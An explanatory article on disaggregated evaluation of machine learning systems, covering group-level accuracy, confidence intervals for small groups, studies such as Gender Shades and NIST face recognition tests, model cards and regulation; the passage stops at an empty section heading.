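# Reporting machine learning performance by group before deployment, and the cheaper checks used during training

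## What it means to report performance by group

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a machine learning system's performance separately for each group of people it affects, and reporting each result. A group is any set of people or inputs that share an attribute, such as an age band, a language or the type of scanner that took an image. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered that clinical trial results appear separately by age, race and gender. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) cite this precedent in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* when they urge developers to publish their models' results by group. In *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) describe this kind of analysis as becoming the accepted norm for machine learning models too.

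A full report takes a lot of labelled data and careful reading. Developers can manage that for one model just before release, but not easily for every version they try before then. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) puts the number of candidate models in practice at "hundreds or thousands". So during training developers use simpler checks, such as overall accuracy, the accuracy for the worst-served group, or a single number for how much the groups differ. Knowing what the full report contains and how precise it is helps in judging these checks.

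### How an average can hide a failure

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard illustration. A test set has 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets everything right for group A and everything wrong for group B. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which looks respectable, but its accuracy for group B is 0%.

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set. If a system is right about everyone in a group that makes up 90% of the test set and wrong about everyone in the other 10%, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. A system that erred on one person in ten in each group would also score 90%. The smaller a group's share, the less its results can affect overall accuracy.

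*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally. For a group *a* and a performance measure *m*, the quantity of interest is μₐ, the value *m* would take over everyone in group *a* who might encounter the system. Nobody can observe μₐ, so the standard approach splits the test set by group and computes *m* on the nₐ people in it from group *a*. The result, Zₐ, is an estimate of μₐ. For the measures the paper uses, Zₐ equals μₐ on average over repeated samples, but any single value may be far from μₐ when nₐ is small.

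### Which measure to apply within each group

Lum and colleagues call *m* the base metric. For a system that sorts cases into two classes, say "disease" and "no disease", there are four possible outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Google, in its machine learning course for developers, builds the common base metrics out of these counts:

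- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
- The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model catches, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN).

Accuracy is the usual metric, but it depends on how common the positive class is. In Google's example, only 1% of cases are positive, so a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but detects none of them. This dependence also distorts comparisons between groups. If a model detects 60% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives in both groups, but positives make up 2% of one group and 30% of the other, its accuracy is about 94% in the first group and 85% in the second, although its error rates are identical. Sutariya and Petersen found a similar effect in a skin-lesion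 classifier, whose accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently mostly because malignant lesions were more common in some of them.

Their second case showed the opposite pattern. They trained a model to read chest X-rays and looked at the label "no finding", where a false positive is a sick patient whom the model marks as clear. The false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups, but they found no significant difference in AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones across all possible cut-offs. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but using one cut-off for everyone produced a different mix of errors in each, which a report giving only AUROC would not have shown.

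Different errors can also harm different people. Barocas and colleagues point out that with a face-recognition lock on an office door, a false positive lets in a stranger and hurts the employer, while a false negative shuts out an employee. An evaluation that reports only one of these error rates cannot reveal a gap between groups in the other, so a full report normally includes several base metrics for each group.

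### Groups and labels

An intersectional group is defined by two or more attributes at once, such as women over 65. The term goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, and Mitchell and colleagues retell one of her examples, a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A model's results can likewise look acceptable by gender and by race but not for the two combined. The best-known example in machine learning is the 2018 Gender Shades study, which found that three commercial gender classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall.

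Combining attributes quickly shrinks the groups. In a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, Herlihy and colleagues counted 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80.

The calculation needs two labels for each person. The outcome label is the correct answer, or a grade, that the evaluator scores the model's output against. The group label records which group the person belongs to. Either label can be missing or wrong.

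Outcome labels often stand in for something harder to observe. Herlihy and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that refers patients to extra care after they leave hospital, and use readmission within 30 days as a proxy for having needed that care. Poor measurement or past discrimination can make such a label less accurate for some groups. If that happens and nobody can identify how the label is inaccurate, Barocas and colleagues consider the results meaningless, however careful the design.

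Many datasets do not record which groups people belong to. Evaluators can ask people, which is the most reliable method for something like gender. They can also infer group membership from appearance, but they may get it wrong or assign someone a category that person would reject. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people have chosen for themselves, or else labels clearly identified as someone's perception.

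An evaluation covers only the groups that somebody thought to record. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests how much this matters, using 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups taken from the recorded metadata, and from 0.61 to 0.90 across groups that an algorithm found in the data. The second range is wider partly by design, because the algorithm searches for groups where the model does poorly. But many of the groups it found corresponded to recognisable features of the patients or of how the images were taken, so they were probably not just noise.

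### The development loop

Google's *Datasets*, a lesson on dividing up data, describes how developers usually split labelled data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The other two sets are held out from training. The developer uses the validation set to compare versions of the model, and the test set to measure the chosen version.

The developer trains a model, scores it on the validation set, changes something, and trains again. The change is often to a hyperparameter, a setting the developer chooses rather than one the model learns. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each update. Each version is a candidate model, and so is each checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training. When the validation scores stop improving or the budget runs out, the developer measures the best candidate on the test set. Ideally the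 developer uses the test set only once, because a held-out set becomes less trustworthy as it informs more decisions.

Sutariya and Petersen trained an X-ray model on 37,439 images, scored checkpoints on 1,972 validation images, and kept the one with the best AUROC. They then broke down the results by racial group for that checkpoint only, using a separate test set of 1,757 images that they had built to include enough patients from each of five groups. This is a normal way to work, but it means they chose the model for the group analysis using a single score that took no account of groups.

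### A running example

Suppose a developer has finished training and choosing a model, and now tests it on 2,000 people in four groups. One group is large, two are medium-sized, and one is small, and the model performs badly on the small group. The figures are invented, but this pattern is common.

| Group | People | Correct | Accuracy | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
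| A | 1,200 | 1,104 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.905 to 0.935 |
| B | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.013 | 0.874 to 0.926 |
| C | 250 | 220 | 0.88 | 0.021 | 0.840 to 0.920 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.057 | 0.689 to 0.911 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,814 | 0.907 | 0.006 | 0.894 to 0.920 |

The overall accuracy of 0.907 is close to A's because 60% of the people are in A. Only 2.5% are in D, so if D's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the overall figure would drop by half a percentage point, well within its margin of error. If the model were wrong about all 50 people in D, overall accuracy would still be 0.887.

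The last two columns express how far each accuracy might be off by chance. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a proportion *p* that comes from *n* independent cases, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and an approximate 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If somebody drew fresh test sets of the same size over and over, about 95% of the intervals built this way should contain the true accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score, which costs nothing and which many published results omit.

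The margin is about 1.5 percentage points either side for group A and about 11 for D, so the test is least precise for the group that most needs checking. Most of the difference comes from group size. The error shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so halving D's margin would take four times as many people from D. The rest comes from the p(1 − p) term, which grows as accuracy falls towards one half.

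The estimated gap between groups is also imprecise. D trails A by 12 points. For two separate groups, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here it is 5.7 points, which gives an interval from roughly 1 to 23 points. The developer can be fairly confident that D does worse than A but has very little idea how much worse.

For a group as small as D, even this interval is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with known true accuracy, and checked how often the textbook interval contained that accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width. This happens for group B in the 90/10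 example, where the formula implies perfect certainty from only ten people.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other options, the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards one half, but less as *n* grows. It gives 0.67 to 0.89 for group D. For the ten people in the 90/10 example it gives 0 to 0.28, so ten cases are enough to establish a failure when it is that extreme.

All these formulas assume the cases are independent. If the 50 results for D came from five speakers with ten recordings each, the real uncertainty would probably be larger than they give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular language model tests.

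### What a gap does and does not measure

Even if the gap between A and D is real, it needs an explanation before anyone calls it unfair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will not generally do equally well for all of them, because the groups' data differ. For example, if a disease shows up less clearly on one group's scans, no model can detect it as well in that group as in the others. A gap can also come from how the test was put together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face-recognition systems missed more true matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but it noted that the time between the two photographs also differed between the groups.

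The choice of base metric determines which harms an evaluation can detect. Herlihy and colleagues distinguish harms of allocation, where a system distributes something valuable unevenly, from harms in quality of service, where it works less well for some users. To study allocation, evaluators might compare the share of each group that the system refers for extra care, which requires no outcome labels. To study quality of service, they might compare the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong for each group.

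Other harms do not show up in these rates. A chatbot could answer medical questions equally accurately for every group and still demean some of them. Barocas and colleagues treat performance gaps as one type of fairness-related harm. They list outputs that stereotype, demean or erase people as other types, but their paper does not cover evaluations of these. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) sorts them into finer types, such as sentences that ascribe a trait to all members of a group or deny that a subgroup belongs to a larger group. To find such outputs, someone has to examine what the system wrote.

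Erasure is especially hard to define because it concerns what is absent. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparison with a better alternative output, and choosing that alternative requires judging which social patterns a system ought not to reproduce. A meeting summary with no false statements might still count as erasure if it left out one employee's contribution. Erasure can also overlap with poor performance. Liu and colleagues consider a question-answering system that has only English sources and answers badly about non-Western traditions, which is a performance gap and may also be erasure.

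A disaggregated evaluation is also narrower than an audit, although people often use the words interchangeably. Barocas and colleagues avoid "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination, with agreed roles and responsibilities, that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to give others assurance about them. An auditor might well ask for the table of groups A to D, but would also want to know who chose those groups, what happened to the candidate models that the developer discarded, and whether anyone had the authority to hold back the release because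 of the figure for D.

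## Why it is recommended before deployment

The case for measuring results by group before release rests on three claims: an overall score can hide a serious failure, such failures often affect people who are already at a disadvantage, and a developer can do more about a failure before release than after it. The arithmetic in the 90/10 example proves the first claim, but the other two are empirical and need evidence.

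### Where the failures fall

Other fields learned the need to test by group before machine learning did. Mitchell and colleagues recall that crash testers introduced dummies with typically female bodies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women.

The study that did most to bring the practice to public attention in machine learning began by looking at the test data. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, checked who appeared in two existing sets of face photographs. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. So they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, choosing parliaments with many women. A dermatologist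 settled each person's place on a six-point skin scale, and the study counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial services that label a face as male or female. These are the percentages each service got wrong:

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
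| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company could have defended any of the three products using the first column. The gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The set had about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on IBM's 34.7% is roughly 6 points either way.

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. If the four groups had appeared in the same proportions as in IJB-A, the benchmark with the fewest darker-skinned women, the same Microsoft software would have had an average error rate of about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

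Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether lower-quality photographs of the African members could explain the differences in error rates by looking separately at South Africa, where the portraits were of good quality and the members varied most in skin type. Microsoft's service made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it still got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong. The check is useful, but it included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and zero errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. Buolamwini and Gebru also do not claim that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

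Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. A speech recogniser combines a model of sounds with a model of which words tend to follow one another. Barocas and colleagues explain that Koenecke's team ruled out the word model by comparing Black and white people who spoke the same sequence of words, so they could be fairly sure that the sound model caused the gap. Barocas and colleagues also describe a test of six object-recognition systems on pictures of household objects from fifty countries. All six did substantially worse on pictures from poorer countries and homes.

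Gender Shades tested how well software labels a face as male or female. People often cite it as evidence about face recognition, which is the different task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested face recognition for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. In this task, a false positive means matching two different people, and a false negative means failing to match two photographs of the same person.

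False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults.

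Many earlier studies of face recognition could not have found how much false positive rates differ between groups. Operators normally set one similarity threshold for everybody and count any pair of photographs that scores above it as a match. According to Grother and colleagues, most academic studies instead report false negatives at a fixed false positive rate. That hides the difference in false positives, which is the larger one, and misstates the difference in false negatives.

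The evidence shows that failures often, but not always, fall on disadvantaged groups. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, and in Gender Shades the Face++ service did best on darker-skinned men. Some highly accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. NIST (2019) noted that the most equitable search algorithms also ranked among the most accurate, so in this case, at least, a buyer did not have to choose between equity and accuracy.

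The people an error hurts also depend on how the system is used. A false positive at the office door in the earlier example hurts the employer, but in a search for visa fraud it could get an innocent applicant detained. A developer who doesn't know how customers will use the system can measure its false positive and false negative rates but can't tell which kind of error matters more.

### What changes after release

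Researchers repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served groups had dropped from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. But Amazon's and Kairos's services, which the first study had not examined, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

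Two of the three companies nearly closed the gap within months, which shows that most of it was avoidable, although the timing doesn't prove that the publicity caused the repairs. A test on 1,270 photographs was enough to find the gap, and the companies could have run it before putting their products on sale.

Perspective, a text classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem. Mitchell and colleagues compared its first and fifth versions on invented sentences that differed only in their identity terms. The first version did poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already found. The fifth did much better, after the developers had worked on the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine reporting at launch might have caught some of the problem earlier.

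A more recent case from British policing shows why it is awkward to discover a problem late. Officers can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Facial searching began in 2013, and the Home Office commissioned an independent test of the present software in winter 2023.

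The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test using photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference database of about 180,000 custody images. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any candidate scoring above the threshold was a false positive. At a threshold of 0.8, false positives occurred in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% figure combines rates of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

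A stricter threshold of 0.9 removed the false positives, but the software then found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where that person was in the database. This created a new gap between groups, with the software finding 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. An operator choosing between these two thresholds had to accept one gap or the other.

By then the police relied on the system. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year, and that police forces successfully argued against a measure to address it on the grounds that the measure gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it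 about the problem despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office argues that the software alone never decides anything, because a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. These checks reduce the harm, but the test covered only the software, so it did not measure by how much.

The Home Office had the replacement tested on the same photographs before any police force used it. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group when the threshold was between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Outside that range, its accuracy differed between groups. At 7727, for example, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The police therefore know which settings to use before they run their first search, and before any officer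 has come to depend on a different one.

Even a result of zero false positives needs some caution. The volunteers included 60 Black women, each with several photographs. If each woman's photographs tend to succeed or fail together, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The photographs were also sharper than much of what the police get from security cameras, and the Home Office planned an operational trial before relying on the software.

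Tests run before release may not show how a system will perform in use. Barocas and colleagues point out that laboratory images may not match the lighting and poses found in use, and that a laboratory test leaves out the people who act on the results. Grother and colleagues advise owners to measure how their own algorithm performs on their own images. These limits are a reason to keep testing after release as well as before it.

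Developers can test a system's parts separately, while outsiders usually see only its inputs and outputs. But outsiders are independent and may notice groups that the developers overlooked. NIST's programme combines the two to some extent, because companies submit prototypes and an independent body tests them. It still publishes the results by group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, lists each algorithm's best and worst group and the ratio between them. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that differences between groups were falling among the newest entries in NIST's separate tests of age-estimation software.

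### What a model card asks for

Developers who measure performance by group before release need some agreement on what to record. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages that accompanies a released model. It first lists basic details such as the developer, date and version. It then states which uses the developer intends and which the developer considers out of scope, because the intended use determines which groups and errors matter.

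Next the card lists the factors that might affect performance. These include groups of people, instruments such as cameras and microphones, and conditions such as poor light. The developer names the factors that could matter and the ones the evaluation covers, and explains any difference. For example, the developer would have to admit it if no available test set recorded skin type.

The results then appear for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. For a classifier, Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the main error rates, the threshold used and the reason for choosing it.

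The example model card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When it labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. According to the card, the model is therefore better suited to an app that looks for cheerful photographs than to a use where people face consequences for not smiling. This narrows the model's intended use without correcting its errors.

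The test data should also include people who aren't typical users. For a model used in a workplace where most people look alike, Mitchell and colleagues suggest one test set that matches the staff and another with people who are likely to be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly.

A model card's reliability depends on the person who fills it in. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they also recommended outside audits and testing by users.

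### Duties and advice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the law that comes closest to requiring a report by group, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Annex IV, the technical documents that a developer must prepare before putting such a system on the market must include its accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. Under Article 13, the instructions for organisations using the system need to give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Neither provision sets a maximum gap in performance between groups. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

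New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Selection rates need no outcome labels, which makes the audit practical, but they don't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well.

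The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report the performance of AI medical devices by characteristics such as age, sex and race, and it includes a sample model card. Such guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer who ignores it can expect questions. In Britain, public bodies such as the police have a general duty to take equality into account, though it does not prescribe any particular measurement. The Home Office cites this duty in its summary of the face recognition tests.

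### How often developers do it

The best large count of model cards is now old, with data from October 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models then on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found that 32,111, or about 43%, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Few of the model cards included evaluation results. A keyword search found an evaluation section in only 15.4% of the cards, compared with a training section in 74.3%. Of the evaluation sections, 26.9% discussed actual results, or about 4% of all cards. Those results were mostly totals for the whole test set. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 47% of the cards had an evaluation section.

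These figures probably understate how much testing was done. Many of the models were small projects that nobody would use to make decisions about people, and a keyword search can miss relevant text. Developers may also test by group and keep the results private, which Barocas and colleagues suggest is one reason so few well-known evaluations come from developers. But private results do not help a hospital or police force decide what to buy.

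Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. Writing a card therefore takes little time and may increase downloads, but the 40 minutes do not include testing performance by group, which takes more work.

### When unequal results are not a fault

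*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Stephen Pfohl and colleagues, disputes the assumption made so far that a gap between groups is a sign that something has gone wrong. As already mentioned, it argues that the best possible model will not generally do equally well for every group, even with unlimited data and a representative sample. The paper does assume that predicting accurately for every group is the right goal.

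The argument uses causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to show how two groups differ. The groups may differ in characteristics such as age, while the same characteristics carry the same risk in both. An illness may be more common in one group but look the same on a test in both. Or the illness may show up differently in each group. Each of these situations affects a table of results by group differently.

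One of the paper's simulations shows the problem. Suppose two groups are the same size, but half of the first is ill and only a tenth of the second. A blood test gives normally distributed results that average +1 in ill people and −1 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A model flags anyone whose chance of illness is above 50%.

If the model uses group membership, it should demand stronger evidence from someone in the second group, where illness is rare. The best cut-off on the blood test is 0 for the first group and about 1.1 for the second. If the model ignores group membership, the best single cut-off is about 0.42. The results are:

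| Information the model uses | Group | Ill people caught | Healthy people flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and group | Half ill | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Test and group | One tenth ill | 46% | 2% | 93% |
| Test only | Half ill | 72% | 8% | 82% |
| Test only | One tenth ill | 72% | 8% | 90% |

The model that uses group membership looks much less fair because the share of ill people it catches differs by 38 percentage points between the groups, but it is more accurate for both. The other model has identical error rates in each group, but its scores mean different things. When it gives someone a 50% chance of illness, the real chance is 70% in the first group and 21% in the second. A reviewer who insisted on equal error rates would pick this model even though it is less accurate for both groups.

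That does not quite settle which model is better, because accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. In the second group, the more accurate model misses 54 of every 100 ill people, while the other misses 28. If missing an illness is much worse than a false alarm, a 50% threshold is the wrong choice. The example shows that equal error rates are a poor test of fairness, but deciding what a good result would be requires judging how bad each kind of error is.

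Pfohl and colleagues do not propose to drop results by group. They recommend a second calculation beside them. The evaluator first states how the groups are believed to differ, preferably with a causal graph, and picks a variable that might explain the gap. Then the evaluator reweights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest, and compares the model's performance in the reweighted population with its performance in the group. In symbols, if *m* is the performance measure, *a* the group and *Mₐ* the average of *m* over the reweighted population, the comparison is

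Tₐ = (average of *m* in group *a*) − Mₐ

where each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with that value of the variable belongs to group *a*. If Tₐ is close to zero, the chosen variable accounts for the difference.

The model that uses only the blood test has an accuracy of 86.1% over both groups together and 90.2% in the second group, a difference of about 4 points. If we reweight everyone so that a tenth are ill, the model still detects 72% of ill people and correctly classifies 92% of healthy people, so its accuracy becomes 0.1 × 0.718 + 0.9 × 0.923, or 90.2%. Tₐ is zero, and the whole difference comes from how common the illness is.

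The right variable to reweight by depends on how the groups differ and whether the model uses group membership. If the groups differ only in their characteristics, the evaluator should reweight by those characteristics. If the model uses group membership, reweighting by the share of ill people no longer works, even in this simple example. The evaluator can instead reweight by the model's score, which tests whether the same score means the same risk in each group.

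The calculation can still be informative with real data, where nobody knows the true graph. Pfohl and colleagues applied it to census records from California. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in characteristics such as education and working hours explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups. When a model predicted who had public health insurance, such differences generally did not explain the gap, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. A developer would want to investigate the second gap.

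The remedy can hide a gap that comes from a bad model. Suppose a developer trained a face classifier on very few darker-skinned women. A photograph largely reveals who belongs to that group, so when the evaluator reweights everyone to look like the group, nearly all the weight falls on the group's own members. The evaluator then compares the group with itself and finds no difference. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate poor fit from differences that even the best model would have. For Gender Shades, the better evidence is that Microsoft cut its gap from 20.8 points to 1.5 in little more than a year, which shows that the gap was not a limit set by the data.

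A harder problem arises when the data leave people out, for example because ill people in one group are less likely to reach the hospital that supplies the records. In one of the paper's simulations, the data include 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but only half of the ill people in group A and a quarter of those in group B. Among patients whose true chance of illness is 50%, illness then appears in the records of 38% of those included from group A and 24% of those included from group B. A model that learned these records perfectly would underestimate the risk for both groups, and by more for group B.

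Testing the model on held-out records from the same hospital would not expose the error caused by missing patients. Its scores would match the recorded outcomes in both groups, and reweighting those records would not help because the missing patients are not among them. To correct the estimate, the developer needs information from outside the test set about who is missing and why.

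## What one full report takes, and what repeating it costs

Most of the work in a full report comes before anyone computes a result, because calculation alone cannot make up for people missing from a test set. Barocas and colleagues set out the choices an evaluator has to make, mostly with examples from face recognition. Suppose a company has built the office door lock they describe, which compares a camera picture of the person at the door with stored photographs of employees, and wants a full report before selling it.

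### Deciding what to find out

To learn whether the lock will shut people out more often in some groups, and how often, the company should test the whole system. If it already suspects a difference and wants to know why, it may do better to test the parts separately. The software has to find a face in a picture before it can compare that face with anything, so a test that uses only pictures in which the software has already found a face will miss every failure to find one.

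The company also has to choose between an exploratory and a confirmatory evaluation. A confirmatory evaluation tests a claim stated in advance, such as "the lock refuses women over 60 more often than other employees", and has to rule out other explanations for the result. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible problems and allows much more freedom in the design, but someone has to check its findings before treating them as established. According to Barocas and colleagues, a confirmatory evaluation is most feasible with few groups and few other influences on performance, and most well-known evaluations are really exploratory. A report that covers dozens of groups will nearly always be exploratory.

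The company then has to choose which groups to compare. It could use social categories such as race and gender, or visible properties such as skin tone, glasses and hair length. Social categories matter because they define some of the most disadvantaged groups in society, but someone has to determine who belongs to each one. Visible properties avoid some of that difficulty, but someone still has to decide how short "short hair" is, and you can't infer much about gender from results about hair length. Some people may also not want the evaluation to happen, since a dataset that records who belongs to a vulnerable group can do harm.

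The company needs both the false positive rate and the false negative rate as base metrics. If the lock recognises 99% of employees in one group and 98% in another, the two figures look almost the same, but the second group gets shut out twice as often. Barocas and colleagues therefore favour reporting error rates rather than success rates. They also point out that a gap can look small as a difference and large as a ratio. If the false negative rate is 0.01 for women and 0.1 for non-binary people, the difference is only 9 percentage points, but non-binary people face ten times the risk.

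Then there is everything else that affects performance. Poor light makes face detection worse, and it does so more for people with darker skin. The company could deal with lighting in any of these ways:

- It could test in the conditions that customers will have, with the same mix of people and light. This is comparatively easy and estimates the gap that people will actually experience. But if most night-shift workers belong to one group, the company won't know whether the group or the darkness explains the errors.
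- It could hold the light constant and test everyone in a bright room. Any gap that remains is more likely to come from group membership, but the test will miss a problem that appears only in the dark.
- It could test every group in both good and bad light, in the same proportions. This gives the most conclusive answer and needs the most data. With 40 groups and two kinds of lighting there are 80 combinations to fill, and if the company also wants people with and without glasses there are 160.

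Sometimes the proportions cannot be made equal because some hairstyles, for example, are much more common in one gender. A regression model can then adjust for the difference, but it usually relies on strong assumptions about the data. No method can separate two influences that always occur together. If the people wearing glasses in the test pictures are exactly the people standing in bad light, the company cannot tell whether the glasses or the light causes the lock's errors.

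### Getting the data

The evaluator now needs test cases with both outcome labels and group labels. Barocas and colleagues compare four ways to get them:

| Source | Time and money | People from small groups | Group labels | Consent and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Least | Often too few | Often missing | Rarely any way to contact people |
| Data scraped from the web | More time, cost varies | Enough, if the evaluator picks good sources | Usually have to be added | Difficult |
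| Data from the place of use | More time than reuse, cost varies | Only as many as the system meets there | Sometimes missing | Sometimes possible |
| New data from volunteers | By far the most | As many as the evaluator can recruit | People can state their own | Straightforward |

The cheap options tend to fail on the points that matter most for a report by group. Gender Shades used parliamentary portraits scraped from the web, which provided balanced groups and fairly uniform lighting and pose but had no labels for age, glasses or hairstyle. Well-lit official portraits would also be a poor guide to what the door lock's wall-mounted camera sees in the evening.

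Data from the place of use solves that problem, but a system has no users before release. Evaluators can sometimes use existing records instead. Before Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided whether to use a model that predicts risks to children, researchers tested candidate models on the county's records.

Recruiting volunteers gives the evaluator the most control. The company could install a prototype lock in an office, invite people from every group to use it in different light, and ask them which groups they belong to. This is slow and expensive, and it places the greatest burden on people in small and disadvantaged groups. The collection method can also exclude the people it is meant to reach. One study found that many people with disabilities were unable to record and upload the video or speech samples that could have made systems work better for them.

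A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it does not correct bias in how the cases were chosen. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrate this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* using PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every answer they got from language models, so the true averages are known. They drew samples in which answers that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as other answers, much as a company might end up grading mostly the conversations that drew complaints. As the samples grew, the estimates stayed wrong by a similar amount, and the 95% intervals contained the truth far less than 95% of the time.

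### How many people it takes

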